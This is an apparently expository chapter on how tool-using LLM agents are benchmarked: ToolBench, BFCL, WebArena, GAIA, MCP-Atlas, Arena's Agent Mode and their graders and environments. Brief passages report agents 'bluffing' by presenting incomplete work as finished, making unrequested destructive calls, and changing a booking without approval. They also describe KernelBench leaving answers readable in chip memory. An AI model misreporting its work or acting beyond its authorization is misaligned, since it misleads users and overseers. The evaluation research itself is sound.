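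For *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) collected 16,464 *APIs* (here, functions that a program can call over the internet) from the online marketplace RapidAPI. The APIs cover 49 categories, such as weather, sport and finance. The researchers started with 53,190 and discarded those that were broken or slow, or that returned useless output.

ChatGPT then wrote nearly 200,000 instructions that would require these APIs, and Qin and colleagues kept 126,486 worked solutions to train their own model, ToolLLaMA. The test set has only about 1,100 instructions, judging by how the scores are rounded. The researchers gave ChatGPT sample instructions as a guide. In one, a user wants to name a kitten after Kobe and throw it a birthday party, and needs cat facts, basketball news and a hotel in Houston. This takes three tools, but no lookup depends on another, so it isn't a composed task.

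At each step, the model writes a thought, the name of an API and the arguments, and receives the API's real response, shortened if necessary. Two extra functions let it deliver a final answer or give up. In the main tests, the model receives the small set of APIs from which ChatGPT wrote the instruction, so it doesn't have to search the catalogue. In a separate test, a search program picked five APIs from the catalogue for ToolLLaMA, which did about as well as in the main tests (67.3%, compared with 66.7%).

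Tests such as the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) began by checking individual calls, whereas ToolBench judges the whole attempt. It has no fixed answer key because information such as weather and news changes. Instead, ChatGPT judges each attempt at least four times, and the majority verdict decides. These verdicts matched people's in 87.1% of cases. An agent also passes if it tries all the APIs, finds nothing useful and gives up. This is fair to the agent, but a pass doesn't always mean the user got what they wanted.

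GPT-4 passed 71.1% of the tests. Qin and colleagues did not measure human performance, but they showed how much the harness affects the score. In the ordinary loop, known as ReAct, the model thinks, acts, reads the result and continues along a single path. Their alternative lets the model backtrack to an earlier point and try something else. This raised ChatGPT's pass rate from 40.2% to 64.8%, above GPT-4's 57.2% in the ordinary loop. Backtracking uses more model calls, but that doesn't explain the whole gain. In a preliminary experiment, ReAct reached 44.5% when it could restart until it had used the same budget, compared with 63.8% for backtracking. The method suits lookups, which an agent can abandon without consequences, but in the hotel example, going back to an earlier point in the conversation would not refund the payment.

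### WebArena and GAIA scores in 2026

By 2026, agents had closed most of the gap with people on WebArena and all of it on GAIA. Steel, which maintains leaderboards for agents, listed 74.3% as the best WebArena score in July 2026. WebTactix, the agent that achieved it, uses DeepSeek v3.2, an open-weight model that was not among the strongest at the time. CustomGPT.ai reported in *CustomGPT.ai Reaches #1 on GAIA with a Provider-Agnostic Agent Harness* (2026) that its system answered 281 of GAIA's 301 private test questions correctly (93.36%) and scored 89.80% on Level 3. In 2023, people had scored 92% overall and 87% on Level 3.

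Neither leaderboard is now much use for deciding which leading model is best. The top system on GAIA misses only 20 questions, and Mialon and colleagues concede that some ambiguous questions may remain. Steel also notes that the top entries combine several models, so a score usually can't be credited to a single model.

WebArena leaves more room for improvement, but its scores depend heavily on the harness. Wizwand's *Autonomous Web Navigation on WebArena (refactored)*, a collection of published results on a revised version of the test, lists five GPT-5 scores ranging from 26.4% to 86.3%. Two leading models are unlikely to differ by that much, so rankings that mix harnesses mostly reflect differences between harnesses.

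WebArena can still distinguish a strong model from a small one when both use the same harness. Wizwand's *Web Agent Navigation on WebArena (test)* lists April 2026 scores of 53.8% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41.5% for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. Further training raised a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 31% to 41.5%.

Newer tests are harder in other ways. OSWorld 2.0 has long tasks on a desktop computer. In Gaia2, GAIA's successor, the environment keeps changing while the agent works, and some tasks have deadlines. According to Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard*, no system was best at everything when the test came out, and stronger reasoning often made agents too slow for urgent tasks.

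### What researchers gave up

The new tests cover less than the old exams. AgentBench's test set needs around 13,000 model calls, about as many as MMLU, but it has only 1,091 problems in eight environments, while MMLU has some 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. A GAIA question takes about two hours of human work to write and check, or more than 900 hours for all 466. ToolBench avoided this work by having ChatGPT write the instructions, but some came out like the one about the kitten's birthday party.

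Running the tests also costs more. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project to test many agents under common conditions, ran GAIA's 165 public questions with 14 models and two harnesses. These are four of its 23 results:

| Harness | Model | Correct | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAL Generalist Agent | Claude Opus 4, high reasoning | 64.8% | $665.89 |
| HAL Generalist Agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high reasoning | 64.2% | $122.49 |
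| HAL Generalist Agent | o4-mini, low reasoning | 58.2% | $73.26 |
| Open Deep Research | Claude Opus 4 | 57.6% | $1,686.07 |

The most expensive of these runs cost over $10 per question and had the lowest score. The first two runs' scores differ by one question, though one run cost more than five times as much as the other.

Results also became harder to reproduce exactly, though less so for WebArena, because testers can reset its sites. Agents tested on GAIA read live web pages, so *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) treats an agent's success on any one question as partly a matter of chance. Mialon and colleagues could not exactly reproduce their own GPT-4 result because ChatGPT's plugins kept changing or disappearing. ToolBench's APIs were also unstable, so *StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with stored and simulated responses.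 Researchers still use that version, and *Notation Matters* (2026), for example, ran 330 of its tasks.

The most important change may be that scores no longer cleanly separate the model from its harness. Even in HELM, the prompt alone could change a score a great deal, but an agent's harness can also retry failed calls, search several paths or check the result. Mialon and colleagues defend testing the whole system, partly because future models may take over work that separate tools do now. This suits a buyer who will use the whole system, but a researcher comparing models still has to keep the harness fixed.

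### Arena's Agent Mode

A later agent benchmark came from Arena, which grew out of the MT-Bench researchers' older chat benchmark, Chatbot Arena. In June 2026, Arena published a leaderboard based on its Agent Mode, in which visitors give agents their own work. Visitors set 160,480 tasks in one week, and writing code was the largest category, at 17.5%. About three quarters of sessions used at least one tool, and the average session had 16.5 tool calls.

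Instead of collecting votes between two replies, as it does for chat, Arena (2026) follows single sessions and measures five signals:

- *Confirmed success:* whether the user's last click on a task was approval or disapproval.
- *Praise or complaint:* whether the user's messages contain more of one or the other.
- *Steerability:* whether the user accepts the agent's fix after correcting it.
- *Recovery:* how many further commands the agent needs after one of its shell commands fails.
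- *Tool hallucination:* whether the agent tries to use a tool that doesn't exist.

Arena assigns a model to each session at random, as in a medical trial, so that no model systematically gets easier tasks or friendlier users. For each signal, it then calculates

net improvement of model *m* = average result with *m* − average result with a randomly chosen model

and averages the five. If users approved 60% of tasks overall and 70% of those done by one model, for example, that model would get +10 points on the first signal. This method deals directly with the problem of separating model and harness. Arena plans to randomise parts of the harness as well, but its first leaderboard compares only the main models that choose which tools to call.

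By August 13, 2026, the leaderboard covered 49 models and almost 1.8 million sessions. Arena reported that Claude Opus 5 led with +12.19% at $1.78 per task, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol with +10.86% at $1.38. These figures distinguish leading models on tasks that nobody wrote for a test. On November 18, Arena updated the signals and introduced a new Agent Arena Index, so later scores may not be comparable.

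Agent Mode has no answer key and no expected final state. Three of its five signals depend on how the user reacts, and the other two depend on whether the agent handles its tools properly. Arena reports that agents sometimes present incomplete work as finished, which it calls "bluffing", and a user who doesn't notice may well click "approve". The traveller in the hotel example would probably have approved the attempts that broke the company's policy.

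## How tasks combine several tool calls

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), from the University of California, Berkeley, is the standard test of whether a model can write a correct tool call. It started with requests that a model can answer in one go, and later versions added tasks in which one call builds on another. In *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that leading models excelled at single-turn calls but still had trouble with memory, long tasks and decisions that depend on earlier results.

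### Checking a single call

Inspect Evals' *BFCL* includes an item in which a user describes a die that lands on six 60% of the time and wants to know the chance of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The model receives a description of one function, which takes a number of trials, a number of successes and a probability. The expected call is:

```
calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)
```

The model doesn't have to work out the answer, which is about 0.13%. It only has to put each number in the right argument.

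BFCL's main single-turn check converts each call into an *abstract syntax tree*, a structure with the function's name at the top and the arguments and their values below it. Comparing the calls as text would reject a correct call whose arguments were in a different order. According to *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026), the tree comparison ignores order and formatting but is strict about types, so the text "20" would not pass for the number 20. *UniACE* (2026), which restates BFCL's rules as instructions for a model judge, lists further conditions: the function's name must match exactly, including capital letters; every argument must be in the answer key; and the number of calls must be correct.

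The answer key can list several accepted values for an argument, but not every reasonable one. *Switchcraft* (2026) gives examples of correct calls that BFCL's checker rejects. For a sales-tax function, for instance, a key might accept "CA" but not "California".

BFCL has several types of single-turn items. In Simple items, the model gets one function and has to call it once. In Multiple items, it gets several functions and has to choose one to call once. Parallel items require several calls to the same function, for example to get the odds for two different dice, and Parallel-Multiple items require several calls to different functions. In other items, no available function fits, and the model should not call any.

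### BFCL's longer tasks

In August 2024 Gorilla, the Berkeley project that runs the leaderboard, added requests contributed by companies and users. A month later it added multi-turn conversations, in which the model works with simulated services such as a file system, a trading account and a travel agency. Each of the 200 conversations has four versions. Two give the model everything it needs, and the other two withhold a function or a detail on one turn and supply it on the next.

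Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *CAREFUL-Bench*, read the code that grades these conversations. For each turn, the grader runs the model's calls on one copy of the services and a set of reference calls on another. The turn passes if both copies end up with the same visible records and the model's results so far include everything the reference calls returned. The model may make its calls in a different order or make extra lookups. A conversation passes only if every turn passes.

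This scheme doesn't penalize extra calls, so a model that deletes a file and then recreates it can score as well as one that leaves it alone. Kovalenko and Redchych rescored the logged conversations of 11 open models and failed any that contained a destructive call nobody had requested, among other faults. The ranking hardly changed, but such calls lowered the leading model's score by 14.5 percentage points. BFCL's official score is therefore a better guide to how these models rank than to how safely they would handle real files.

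The user in these conversations follows a fixed script and never answers the model's questions. This matters most in the two versions where something is missing and the model is supposed to ask for it. Liu and Han (2026), in *Asking Earns Nothing*, found that the grader skips the turn where the model should ask. The model gets no credit for asking which stock to buy, and it is penalized for guessing only if the guess spoils a later turn. If it asks again before placing the order, it fails the conversation.

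To test whether models act only when they should, Liu and Han paired each incomplete request with a complete version. A model should act on the complete request and hold back on the incomplete one. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 acted on 83.4% of the complete requests and held back on 78.0% of the incomplete ones, the best average of seven models. Its official score on the same incomplete items was 32.7%, which ranked sixth. When Liu and Han added one line telling GPT-5.4 not to ask questions, its official score on conversations with a missing detail rose from 31.5% to 45.0%, but it also became twice as likely to act on an incomplete request. A developer can therefore raise a model's score on this part of BFCL by making it guess more often.

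V4 of Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, released in July 2025, added web search, memory management and a test of sensitivity to format. *AgenticQwen* (2026) describes the web tasks, in which the model has to write search queries, read the results or open the pages, and combine what it finds. In the memory tasks, the model has to store facts and retrieve them later. BFCL runs the same memory questions with three kinds of storage. In *AgenticQwen*'s results, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B answered 14.2% of them correctly with one kind and 47.1% with another.

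The new tasks also changed what the headline score means. According to *ImproveAnyTask* (2026), web search and memory together count for 40% of the V4 total, multi-turn conversations for 30%, and expert-written single-turn items, user-contributed items and items that need no call for 10% each. LLM Reference's *BFCL* copied these results in October 2026 from the official leaderboard, which Gorilla had last updated in April:

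| Model | Expert-written single-turn items | Multi-turn | Web search | Memory | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 87.56% | 68.00% | 77.50% | 55.70% | 72.38% |
| o3 | 81.94% | 62.25% | 50.50% | 51.83% | 63.05% |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.85% | 28.12% | 75.50% | 45.81% | 55.87% |
| Qwen3-235B | 90.33% | 44.62% | 50.50% | 19.35% | 52.15% |

Qwen3-235B has the highest single-turn score of the four models and the lowest total. GPT-5.2 nearly matches o3 on single-turn items but scores less than half as much on conversations. Some of that gap may come from how the grader treats questions, given what Liu and Han found for GPT-5.4, but Qwen's results on memory tasks need another explanation. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) points out that a model can score close to the maximum on the single-turn part of BFCL and still fail the multi-turn part.

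### Parallel, sequential and nested calls

Several calls can relate to one another in different ways. Suppose that the traveller with the $1,450 suite does have a manager's approval for the move to a deluxe room. An agent could handle the request with five calls:

1. Look up the booking, which gives the hotel, the dates, the price paid and the traveller's customer number.
2. Look up the price of a deluxe room, using the hotel and dates from call 1.
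3. Find the manager's approval, using the customer number from call 1.
4. Change the room, once call 3 has confirmed the approval.
5. Refund the difference between the prices from calls 1 and 2, once call 4 has gone through.

In a graph of these calls, each call is a point, and an arrow runs from each call to any call that depends on it. Arrows run from 1 to 2 and 3, from 3 to 4, and from 1, 2 and 4 to 5. No arrow connects 2 and 3, so these calls are *parallel*, and the agent can make them in either order or at once. Calls 3 and 4 are *sequential* because the approval has to come first, even though the arguments of call 4 don't use its result. Call 5 is *nested* because the amount to refund comes from the results of earlier calls.

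*Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) represents such a graph as *G* = (*C*, *E*), where *C* is the set of calls and *E* is the set of arrows. In BFCL's Parallel and Parallel-Multiple items, *C* contains several calls but *E* is empty. Like ToolBench's request for cat facts, basketball news and a hotel, these items are not composed tasks, because the model can write all the calls before it sees any results.

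Nested calls are much harder for small models. Popescu and colleagues tested Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on BFCL's single-turn items and on NESTful, a benchmark of nested calls. The model scored 93.6% on BFCL but solved only 34.5% of the NESTful tasks. On NESTful, it scored 0.979 out of 1 for choosing the right functions but 0.774 for arguments, and it reproduced the full reference sequence in only 24.6% of cases. The two benchmarks use different functions and requests, so the gap in results doesn't come from nesting alone.

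In practice, many tools need the result of another tool. Partee, Stevens and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents*, counted them at Arcade.dev, a company that connects agents to business software. Of 1,181 tools in its optimised toolkits, 504 need an identifier that only an earlier call can supply. For example, an agent must find an issue in a project tracker before editing it. If the harness offers the editing tool but not the search tool, the agent can't make the edit.

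### Where benchmarks get their composed tasks

Test authors need tasks whose steps depend on one another and whose correct result they know in advance. *Live API-Bench* (Elder, Murthi and colleagues, 2026) builds such tasks from BIRD-SQL, a collection of questions that people wrote about databases, each paired with a query in the database language SQL. A SQL query already combines several operations. To find the school with the best results in a county, for instance, a program must select the county's schools, sort them by result and read off the first name. If each operation becomes a tool call, each call works on what the last one returned.

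The benchmark has three versions of its tools: a few general operations that suit any database, more specific tools for multi-step tasks, and functions like those of an ordinary web service. Together they include more than 2,500 tools over 11 databases. Elder and colleagues tested ten models, which completed between 7% and 47% of the tasks. Agents that could react to each result reached 50%. This small gain suggests that seeing intermediate results solved few of the models' problems. Because the tasks are based on database questions, they end in an answer, and the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent can safely change a record.

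*TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) varies the structure of its tasks more systematically. It has 5,670 requests that each need from three to more than ten tools, drawn from 1,228 working tools for travel, finance, music and seven other fields. Some requests vary in breadth, meaning the number of parallel calls. For these, a language model proposed a set of independent calls whose arguments were all fixed from the start.

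Other requests vary in depth, which is the length of a chain of tool calls. Language models were bad at inventing coherent chains, so He and colleagues first drew a graph of the tools, with an arrow wherever one tool's output could serve as another's input. For example, an arrow runs from a tool that lists airport codes to one that takes a code and returns details of the airport. People then wrote templates that followed these arrows, such as one that goes from a city to a hotel's location and then to the hotel's details. A model filled in the names and wrote the requests.

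TRAJECT-Bench also words each of its parallel tasks in two ways. The simple version states what to look up and how, for example by telling the agent to sort hotels by review score. The hard version mentions only "hotels with good record". Since both require the same calls, a model that passes only the simple version has trouble with interpreting the request, not with the number of calls. TRAJECT-Bench reports that models struggled to work out the right tools from indirect requests. It also reports a bottleneck between short and medium-length tasks, though the models tested, such as Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now well over a year old.

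IBM's benchmark VAKRA combines tool calls with document searches. In the example in IBM's *Introducing VAKRA*, a customer complains about a late order. The agent has to find the customer's records, read the carrier's documents, match the order number to the carrier's own number, and apply a policy written in ordinary language. The carrier's number is an example of a nested argument that no single tool provides in the right form. VAKRA has over 8,000 functions in 62 fields, and its chains have three to seven dependent steps. The easiest of its three levels tests whether agents can use different styles of tool, and the next adds the chains. The hardest also requires documents and policies, so an agent must decide which source to consult before making the next call.

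In all these tasks, the request is complete from the start, but people often reveal what they want bit by bit. In *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, Yu, Liu and colleagues built WildToolBench around this habit. Its users ask for things that need several connected calls, leave out details they mentioned earlier, and move between requests, clarifications and small talk. If a user named a city three messages ago and now asks for "a hotel there", the agent has to find the city in the conversation. None of the 57 models tested scored above 15%. Yu and colleagues conclude that tool use is difficult more because of how users behave than because of artificially complex tasks.

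### MCP-Atlas and the choice of tools

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, tests whether an agent can work out which tools a task needs. It has 1,000 tasks written by experts and 220 tools from 36 real MCP servers, including web search, maps, Slack (messaging) and GitHub (code hosting). The requests never name a tool, a server or an argument.

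For each task, the harness offers between 6 and 37 tools, of which the agent needs only two to eight. On average, it offers about 15 and the agent needs four. The other 11 are *distractor tools*, which look relevant but aren't needed. For example, an agent that has to find a document may see several search tools, only one of which covers the place where the document is. In 98.6% of tasks, the agent needs tools from at least two servers. The reference solutions average 9.8 calls, so an agent typically uses each of its four tools more than once.

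Scale AI tested 20 models, with these results among them:

| Model | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 78.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.6% |
| o3 Pro | 44.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.2% |

A model judge decides whether the final answer contains the required facts. Bandi and colleagues repeated the grading with two other judges, and a model's score varied by 2.1 to 4.6 percentage points depending on the judge. The order of the top three models is therefore uncertain, but all three clearly scored higher than o3 Pro. OpenAI built o3 Pro for difficult reasoning, yet it called no tools in 40% of its failures.

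Bandi and colleagues didn't run the same tasks without the distractors, so it is unknown how much the distractors add to the difficulty. An experiment by Partee and colleagues gives some indication. They gave agents the same office tasks once with a list of 100 tools and once with a search function that returned the best matches. With OpenAI's Codex, the agents completed 273 of 327 tasks with the long list and 276 with the search. Arcade.dev sells the search function, so it presumably had an interest in a larger difference. However, search can miss a tool that the agent needs, which may have offset some of the benefit of a shorter list.

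### The arithmetic of a chain

Even an agent that rarely makes a mistake can fail most long tasks. The earlier calculation for nine steps works for any number of steps *n*, provided that each step succeeds independently with probability *p* and the agent can't repair a mistake:

P(success) = *p* × *p* × … × *p* = *pⁿ*

| Success per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
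| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

Small differences in accuracy on single calls become large differences in success on longer tasks. An agent that gets 90% of steps right fails about two thirds of ten-step tasks, while one that gets 99% right fails about one in ten. The task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, found by solving *pⁿ* = 0.5 for *n*, where *p* is the accuracy per step, is about 7 steps at 90%, 69 at 99% and 138 at 99.5%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) concludes that progress can look slow on short tests while the length of task that models can complete grows quickly.

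Real agents depart from this formula, partly because they can retry a call that returns an error. With two independent tries at each step, a step fails only if both tries do, so a success rate of 90% per step rises to 1 − 0.1² = 99%, and the ten-step chain succeeds 90% of the time instead of 35%. This assumes that the agent notices the failure and that the first try did no damage, which is true of a search that timed out but not of a refund to the wrong customer.

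Agents can also check their own work, which has costs as well as benefits. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) gives a formula for the success rate of a step after a check:

*p*′ = *p*(1 − *fb*) + (1 − *p*)*cr*

Here *c* is the share of errors that the check catches, and *r* is the share of those that the agent then fixes. The check also raises false alarms on a share *f* of correct steps, and the agent breaks a share *b* of those steps. Suppose *p* is 0.95, and *c* and *r* are both 0.8. If *f* is 0.05 and *b* is 0.2, the success rate per step rises to 97.3%, and success over ten steps rises from 60% to 76%. If *f* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.4, the rate per step falls to 90.6% and success over ten steps falls to 37%, so the agent would do better without the check.

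In 2,518 trajectories discussed in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), agents seldom noticed their own errors and often could not recover after the first one.

Errors also tend to cluster by session. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) notes that when they do, a chain can succeed more often than the product of its step success rates. For example, an agent might understand a booking system perfectly in nine sessions out of ten and completely misread it in the tenth. It would get 90% of steps right and also complete 90% of ten-step tasks, because all its errors would fall in the same few sessions.

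Clustering of errors within a single attempt has a different effect. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) examined written reasoning rather than tool calls, and found that models made an error in 8.9% of steps that followed an error, compared with 3.1% of steps that followed a correct one. The higher rate applies only after a mistake, so it makes recovery harder but doesn't reduce the chance of a flawless run.

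Success per step can also fall as a task gets longer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* gave models the whole plan and all the knowledge they needed, and their accuracy on each step still declined. The decline was steeper when the conversation contained their own earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering had less of it. A success rate measured on short tasks may therefore be too high for step 50 of a long one.

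### Measuring the difficulty of composition

Since some of these effects raise success and others lower it, only an experiment can show whether combining steps is difficult in itself. A researcher would need three numbers for the same agent:

- its success rate on each step alone, starting from the correct records and earlier results;
- the product of those rates;
- its observed success rate on the whole chain, with the same checks.

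If the observed success rate on the whole task is below the product of the success rates on the individual steps, combining the steps creates new problems. The agent might lose track of a result or fail to see which step comes next. If the two are equal, the task is only as hard as its parts. An observed rate above the product suggests that the agent recovers from mistakes, that errors cluster in the same tasks, or that the grader is more lenient on the whole task.

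*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) reports this comparison for workflows of up to 20 steps, using the same segments as separate tasks and as parts of a chain. GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of the separate tasks, which gives a predicted success rate of 0.949²⁰ ≈ 35% over 20 steps, but its observed rate was 72.7%. Across models, the prediction was almost exactly right for two steps (84.3% and 84.4%), but at 20 steps the observed rate was 33 percentage points higher than predicted.

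*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, suggests, in line with a common view, that an agent's chance of staying free of errors falls even faster than a constant error rate would predict, because agents seldom undo early errors. *APIFlow-Bench* found the opposite for completed workflows and offers two explanations. One is that a model that handles the early part of a workflow tends to handle the later part too, as in the booking system example. The other is that the grader is more lenient with chains. It checks only the final answer, the records and the earlier steps that later ones depend on, so a slip that would fail a separate task may not matter in a chain. The size of each effect is unclear, so 72.7% does not prove that agents are good at composition, but it does show that multiplying step rates can badly underestimate a strong agent.

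*Atomic-to-Compositional Generalization for Mobile Agents with A New Benchmark and Scheduling System* (2025) tested agents that operate mobile phones on the same instructions twice, once whole and once divided by hand into the best possible sequence of small tasks. All the agents did notably better with the divided version. Dividing the task spares the agent both planning and carrying information from one step to the next, so the experiment shows that these two jobs are hard but not which is harder.

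BFCL could support a cleaner test than *APIFlow-Bench*, because its conversations pass only if every turn passes. *Switchcraft* already scores single turns of these conversations from the correct history, so earlier mistakes can't affect them. Multiplying these single-turn pass rates and comparing the product with the same model's score on whole conversations would avoid grading the chain more leniently than its steps. BFCL's published categories don't allow this comparison, because its single-turn items use different functions from its conversations.

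*Live API-Bench* and TRAJECT-Bench have reference sequences, so researchers could run each call separately with the correct input. This would be harder with MCP-Atlas because, although it stores a reference solution for every task, its live servers may no longer return the same data. In WildToolBench, testing a step outside its conversation and adding the detail that the user mentioned earlier would remove what made the step difficult. GAIA's scores can't provide the comparison because its grader checks only the final answer, which agents may reach by quite different steps.

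### Why the number of calls is a poor guide to difficulty

Developers often describe a task by the number of calls it takes, a number that affects cost but predicts difficulty poorly. BFCL's basic conversations take 5.7 reference calls on average, and GPT-5.2 scores 28% on the multi-turn part. MCP-Atlas's reference solutions take 9.8 calls, yet the same model passes more than two thirds of the tasks. The differences between the benchmarks' graders and harnesses evidently matter more than four extra calls.

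Agents also do not have to follow the reference. Kovalenko and Redchych found that unnecessary steps accounted for 2% to 28% of the text that models had to process on BFCL, depending on the model. A count taken from an agent's trajectory therefore partly measures how many unnecessary steps the agent takes.

A dependency graph describes a task better than the number of calls does. Ten weather lookups for ten cities make a graph with no arrows, so one failed lookup doesn't affect the rest. The five hotel calls include a path of four (booking, approval, room change, refund), so a wrong booking at the start makes every later step on that path wrong. But the graph doesn't show why the original suite task was hard. The agent had no approval for the room change, so the right response was to leave the room unchanged, and a model that made fewer calls would have passed.

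## The systems and simulated users behind the tools

In the hotel example, the agent needs a system that responds to its tool calls and a user who answers its questions. Few benchmark developers can use a real hotel and traveller, so most build substitutes, and an agent's score depends partly on how well these work.

### Four kinds of environment

There are four common ways to answer an agent's tool calls:

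| Environment | What is realistic | What is repeatable | What breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored responses | The content, if it comes from a real service | Every response | Unexpected calls get no answer, and changes have no effect |
| Responses imitated by a language model | The form of the responses and the range of possible calls | Only the responses that the harness saves | The model may invent facts or contradict itself |
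| Local software with a database that testers can reset | The effects of actions on linked records | The starting records and the result of each call | The software is simpler than a real company's and takes a lot of work to build |
| Live services | Everything, including outages | Very little | Data and websites change, and mistakes can affect real people |

A stored response is a saved reply to one specific call, such as a lookup of the traveller's booking by its reference number. Every agent that makes this call gets the same record, but an agent that makes an equally sensible search by customer number gets nothing. The record also doesn't update when an agent changes the booking. If an agent replaced the suite with another room and then checked the booking, the record would still show the suite, and the change would appear to have failed.

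A language model that imitates a tool can answer calls nobody foresaw, because it writes a plausible reply from the tool's documentation and the agent's call. But without the earlier replies, it may give the price of the suite as $1,450 in one lookup and $1,300 in the next, so the agent can't work out the refund. *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) used imitated tools to look for dangerous behaviour without putting anyone at risk. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures it found could have happened with real tools. Newer models probably imitate tools better than GPT-4 did then, but a tester still has to check whether the agent or the imitation caused a failure.

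In a local environment such as Microsoft's ThinkingBox, ordinary program code carries out each call and saves the result. Li and colleagues built its tasks from confidential support cases at real companies, keeping the dependencies among records, approvals and policies but inventing all the people and bookings. They don't claim that the tasks are typical of office work. The environment also has a fixed date. Otherwise, a booking for next week would eventually be in the past, and a different policy rule might apply.

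Testers don't fully control even a local environment. In ThinkingBox's main runs, most of the agents and all the simulated users were models hosted on Microsoft's cloud service. The harness retries a request up to five times if the service is briefly unavailable, and an attempt that still ends in a technical error counts as a failure. There were 63 such errors in a sample of 9,157 conversations, too few to explain large differences between models.

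### ToolBench's disappearing APIs

ToolBench shows the risk of relying on live services in a test. Outside companies ran the functions and could change them, restrict access or shut them down. Less than a year after ToolBench came out, Guo and colleagues could not reproduce its published pass rates. An agent might fail because it had chosen the wrong function or because a weather service had closed, and the score didn't distinguish between the two.

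In their replacement, StableToolBench, the harness handles each call in up to three steps:

1. It looks for a saved response to the same call.
2. If it finds none, it tries the real API.
3. If that fails too, GPT-4 writes a response based on the API's documentation and examples of real responses.

The harness saves each new response, so the next agent that makes the same call gets the same answer. To test the system, Guo and colleagues switched off some of the APIs. Pass rates shifted when agents relied on the real services, but stayed roughly level when they used StableToolBench.

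Guo and colleagues also removed tasks that no agent could solve. Because ToolBench accepted giving up after a fruitless search, broken APIs could make a task easier. Three language models voted on whether each task was solvable, and 765 of about 1,100 tasks remained.

These changes made scores more repeatable, though not necessarily more realistic. If GPT-4 invents a hotel in Houston, every later agent that makes the same call gets the same hotel. This does little harm when the test is whether an agent can choose and combine functions, but it would matter if a grader compared the answer with the real world. In *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025), Guo and colleagues trained a model on real responses from more than 7,000 APIs to make the simulated responses closer to real ones.

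### Reset and isolation

Besides restoring the starting records, Li and colleagues isolate attempts so that no two share database rows, side effects or anything a tool has stored from earlier calls. Before accepting a task, reviewers checked that it returned to the same starting state.

Without this isolation, one mistake can spoil many later results. Suppose an agent attempts the suite task 20 times and changes the room without approval only once. With a fresh copy of the database each time, it scores 95%. If all attempts share a database, the mistake leaves the traveller with a deluxe room, so every later attempt ends with the wrong records even if the agent correctly leaves the booking alone. The agent then scores 95% if the mistake happens on the last attempt, 45% if it happens on the tenth and 0% if it happens on the first.

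Shared records can also make a score too high. In one type of ThinkingBox task, an employee asks to join the remaining courses in an onboarding programme. If one agent enrols the employee, the next may find that no courses are missing and get credit for work it didn't do. Testers often run many attempts at once to save time, and with shared records the result could also depend on which agent was faster.

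Traces of earlier work can also remain in a chip's memory. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in KernelBench, which asks agents to write fast programs for graphics chips. The test software left the correct answers in the chip's memory, where an agent's program could read them instead of calculating its own. The paper also mentions that WebArena's websites, though local copies, limited how many requests they would accept, as real websites can, and that this stopped agents from completing some tasks.

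### When websites change

OSWorld is a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer. The computer is a virtual machine that testers can reset, but some Chrome browser tasks use live websites that other people run and redesign. When Zhu and colleagues checked the 46 Chrome tasks, 13 had broken because a site's layout, addresses or functions had changed.

Many of OSWorld's checks locate an element in a page's code, for example by its position or style label. A redesign can move or rename the element without changing anything that matters to a visitor. An agent may then do everything the task requires and still fail, because the check relies on the old position or label.

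Zhu and colleagues report that the broken tasks lowered the Chrome score of UI-TARS, then the leading open-source agent on OSWorld, by 28 percentage points. The 13 broken tasks make up 28% of the 46 Chrome tasks, so a loss that large would require the agent to have passed all 13 if they had worked. The figure therefore seems more useful as an upper limit than as an estimate of the actual loss. Even a loss half that size could easily change the order of agents on a leaderboard, and it would make agents tested after the redesigns look worse than those tested before.

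The simplest remedy is to freeze the environment when the benchmark is released and avoid outside websites. Zhu and colleagues recommend this, along with stating the exact version of every tool. If a test has to use an outside service, they advise testers to watch for interruptions and stop the run when one occurs. They also suggest an automatic solver, a program that carries out a known correct solution to each task. It can show that each task is possible when the benchmark is new. Testers could also run it before each later test to check whether a task had broken, so that they didn't blame the agent.

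Real websites change, and an agent that can only use last year's version of a shop is not very useful. A frozen environment does not test whether an agent can handle these changes. WebArena's frozen shop is better than a live site for comparing a 2026 model with a 2023 model, but a company that wants an agent to place orders next month also needs to test the agent on the current site.

### Real MCP servers and fixed starting states

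*MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) connects agents to 28 live Model Context Protocol servers with 250 tools for finance, travel, scientific computing and other fields. The tools return real, current data, so the correct answer to a question about share prices or weather may change from one day to the next. MCP-Bench therefore has no fixed answer key for such tasks. Programs check whether the agent's calls are valid and succeed, and a language model rates how well the agent planned its work and completed the task.

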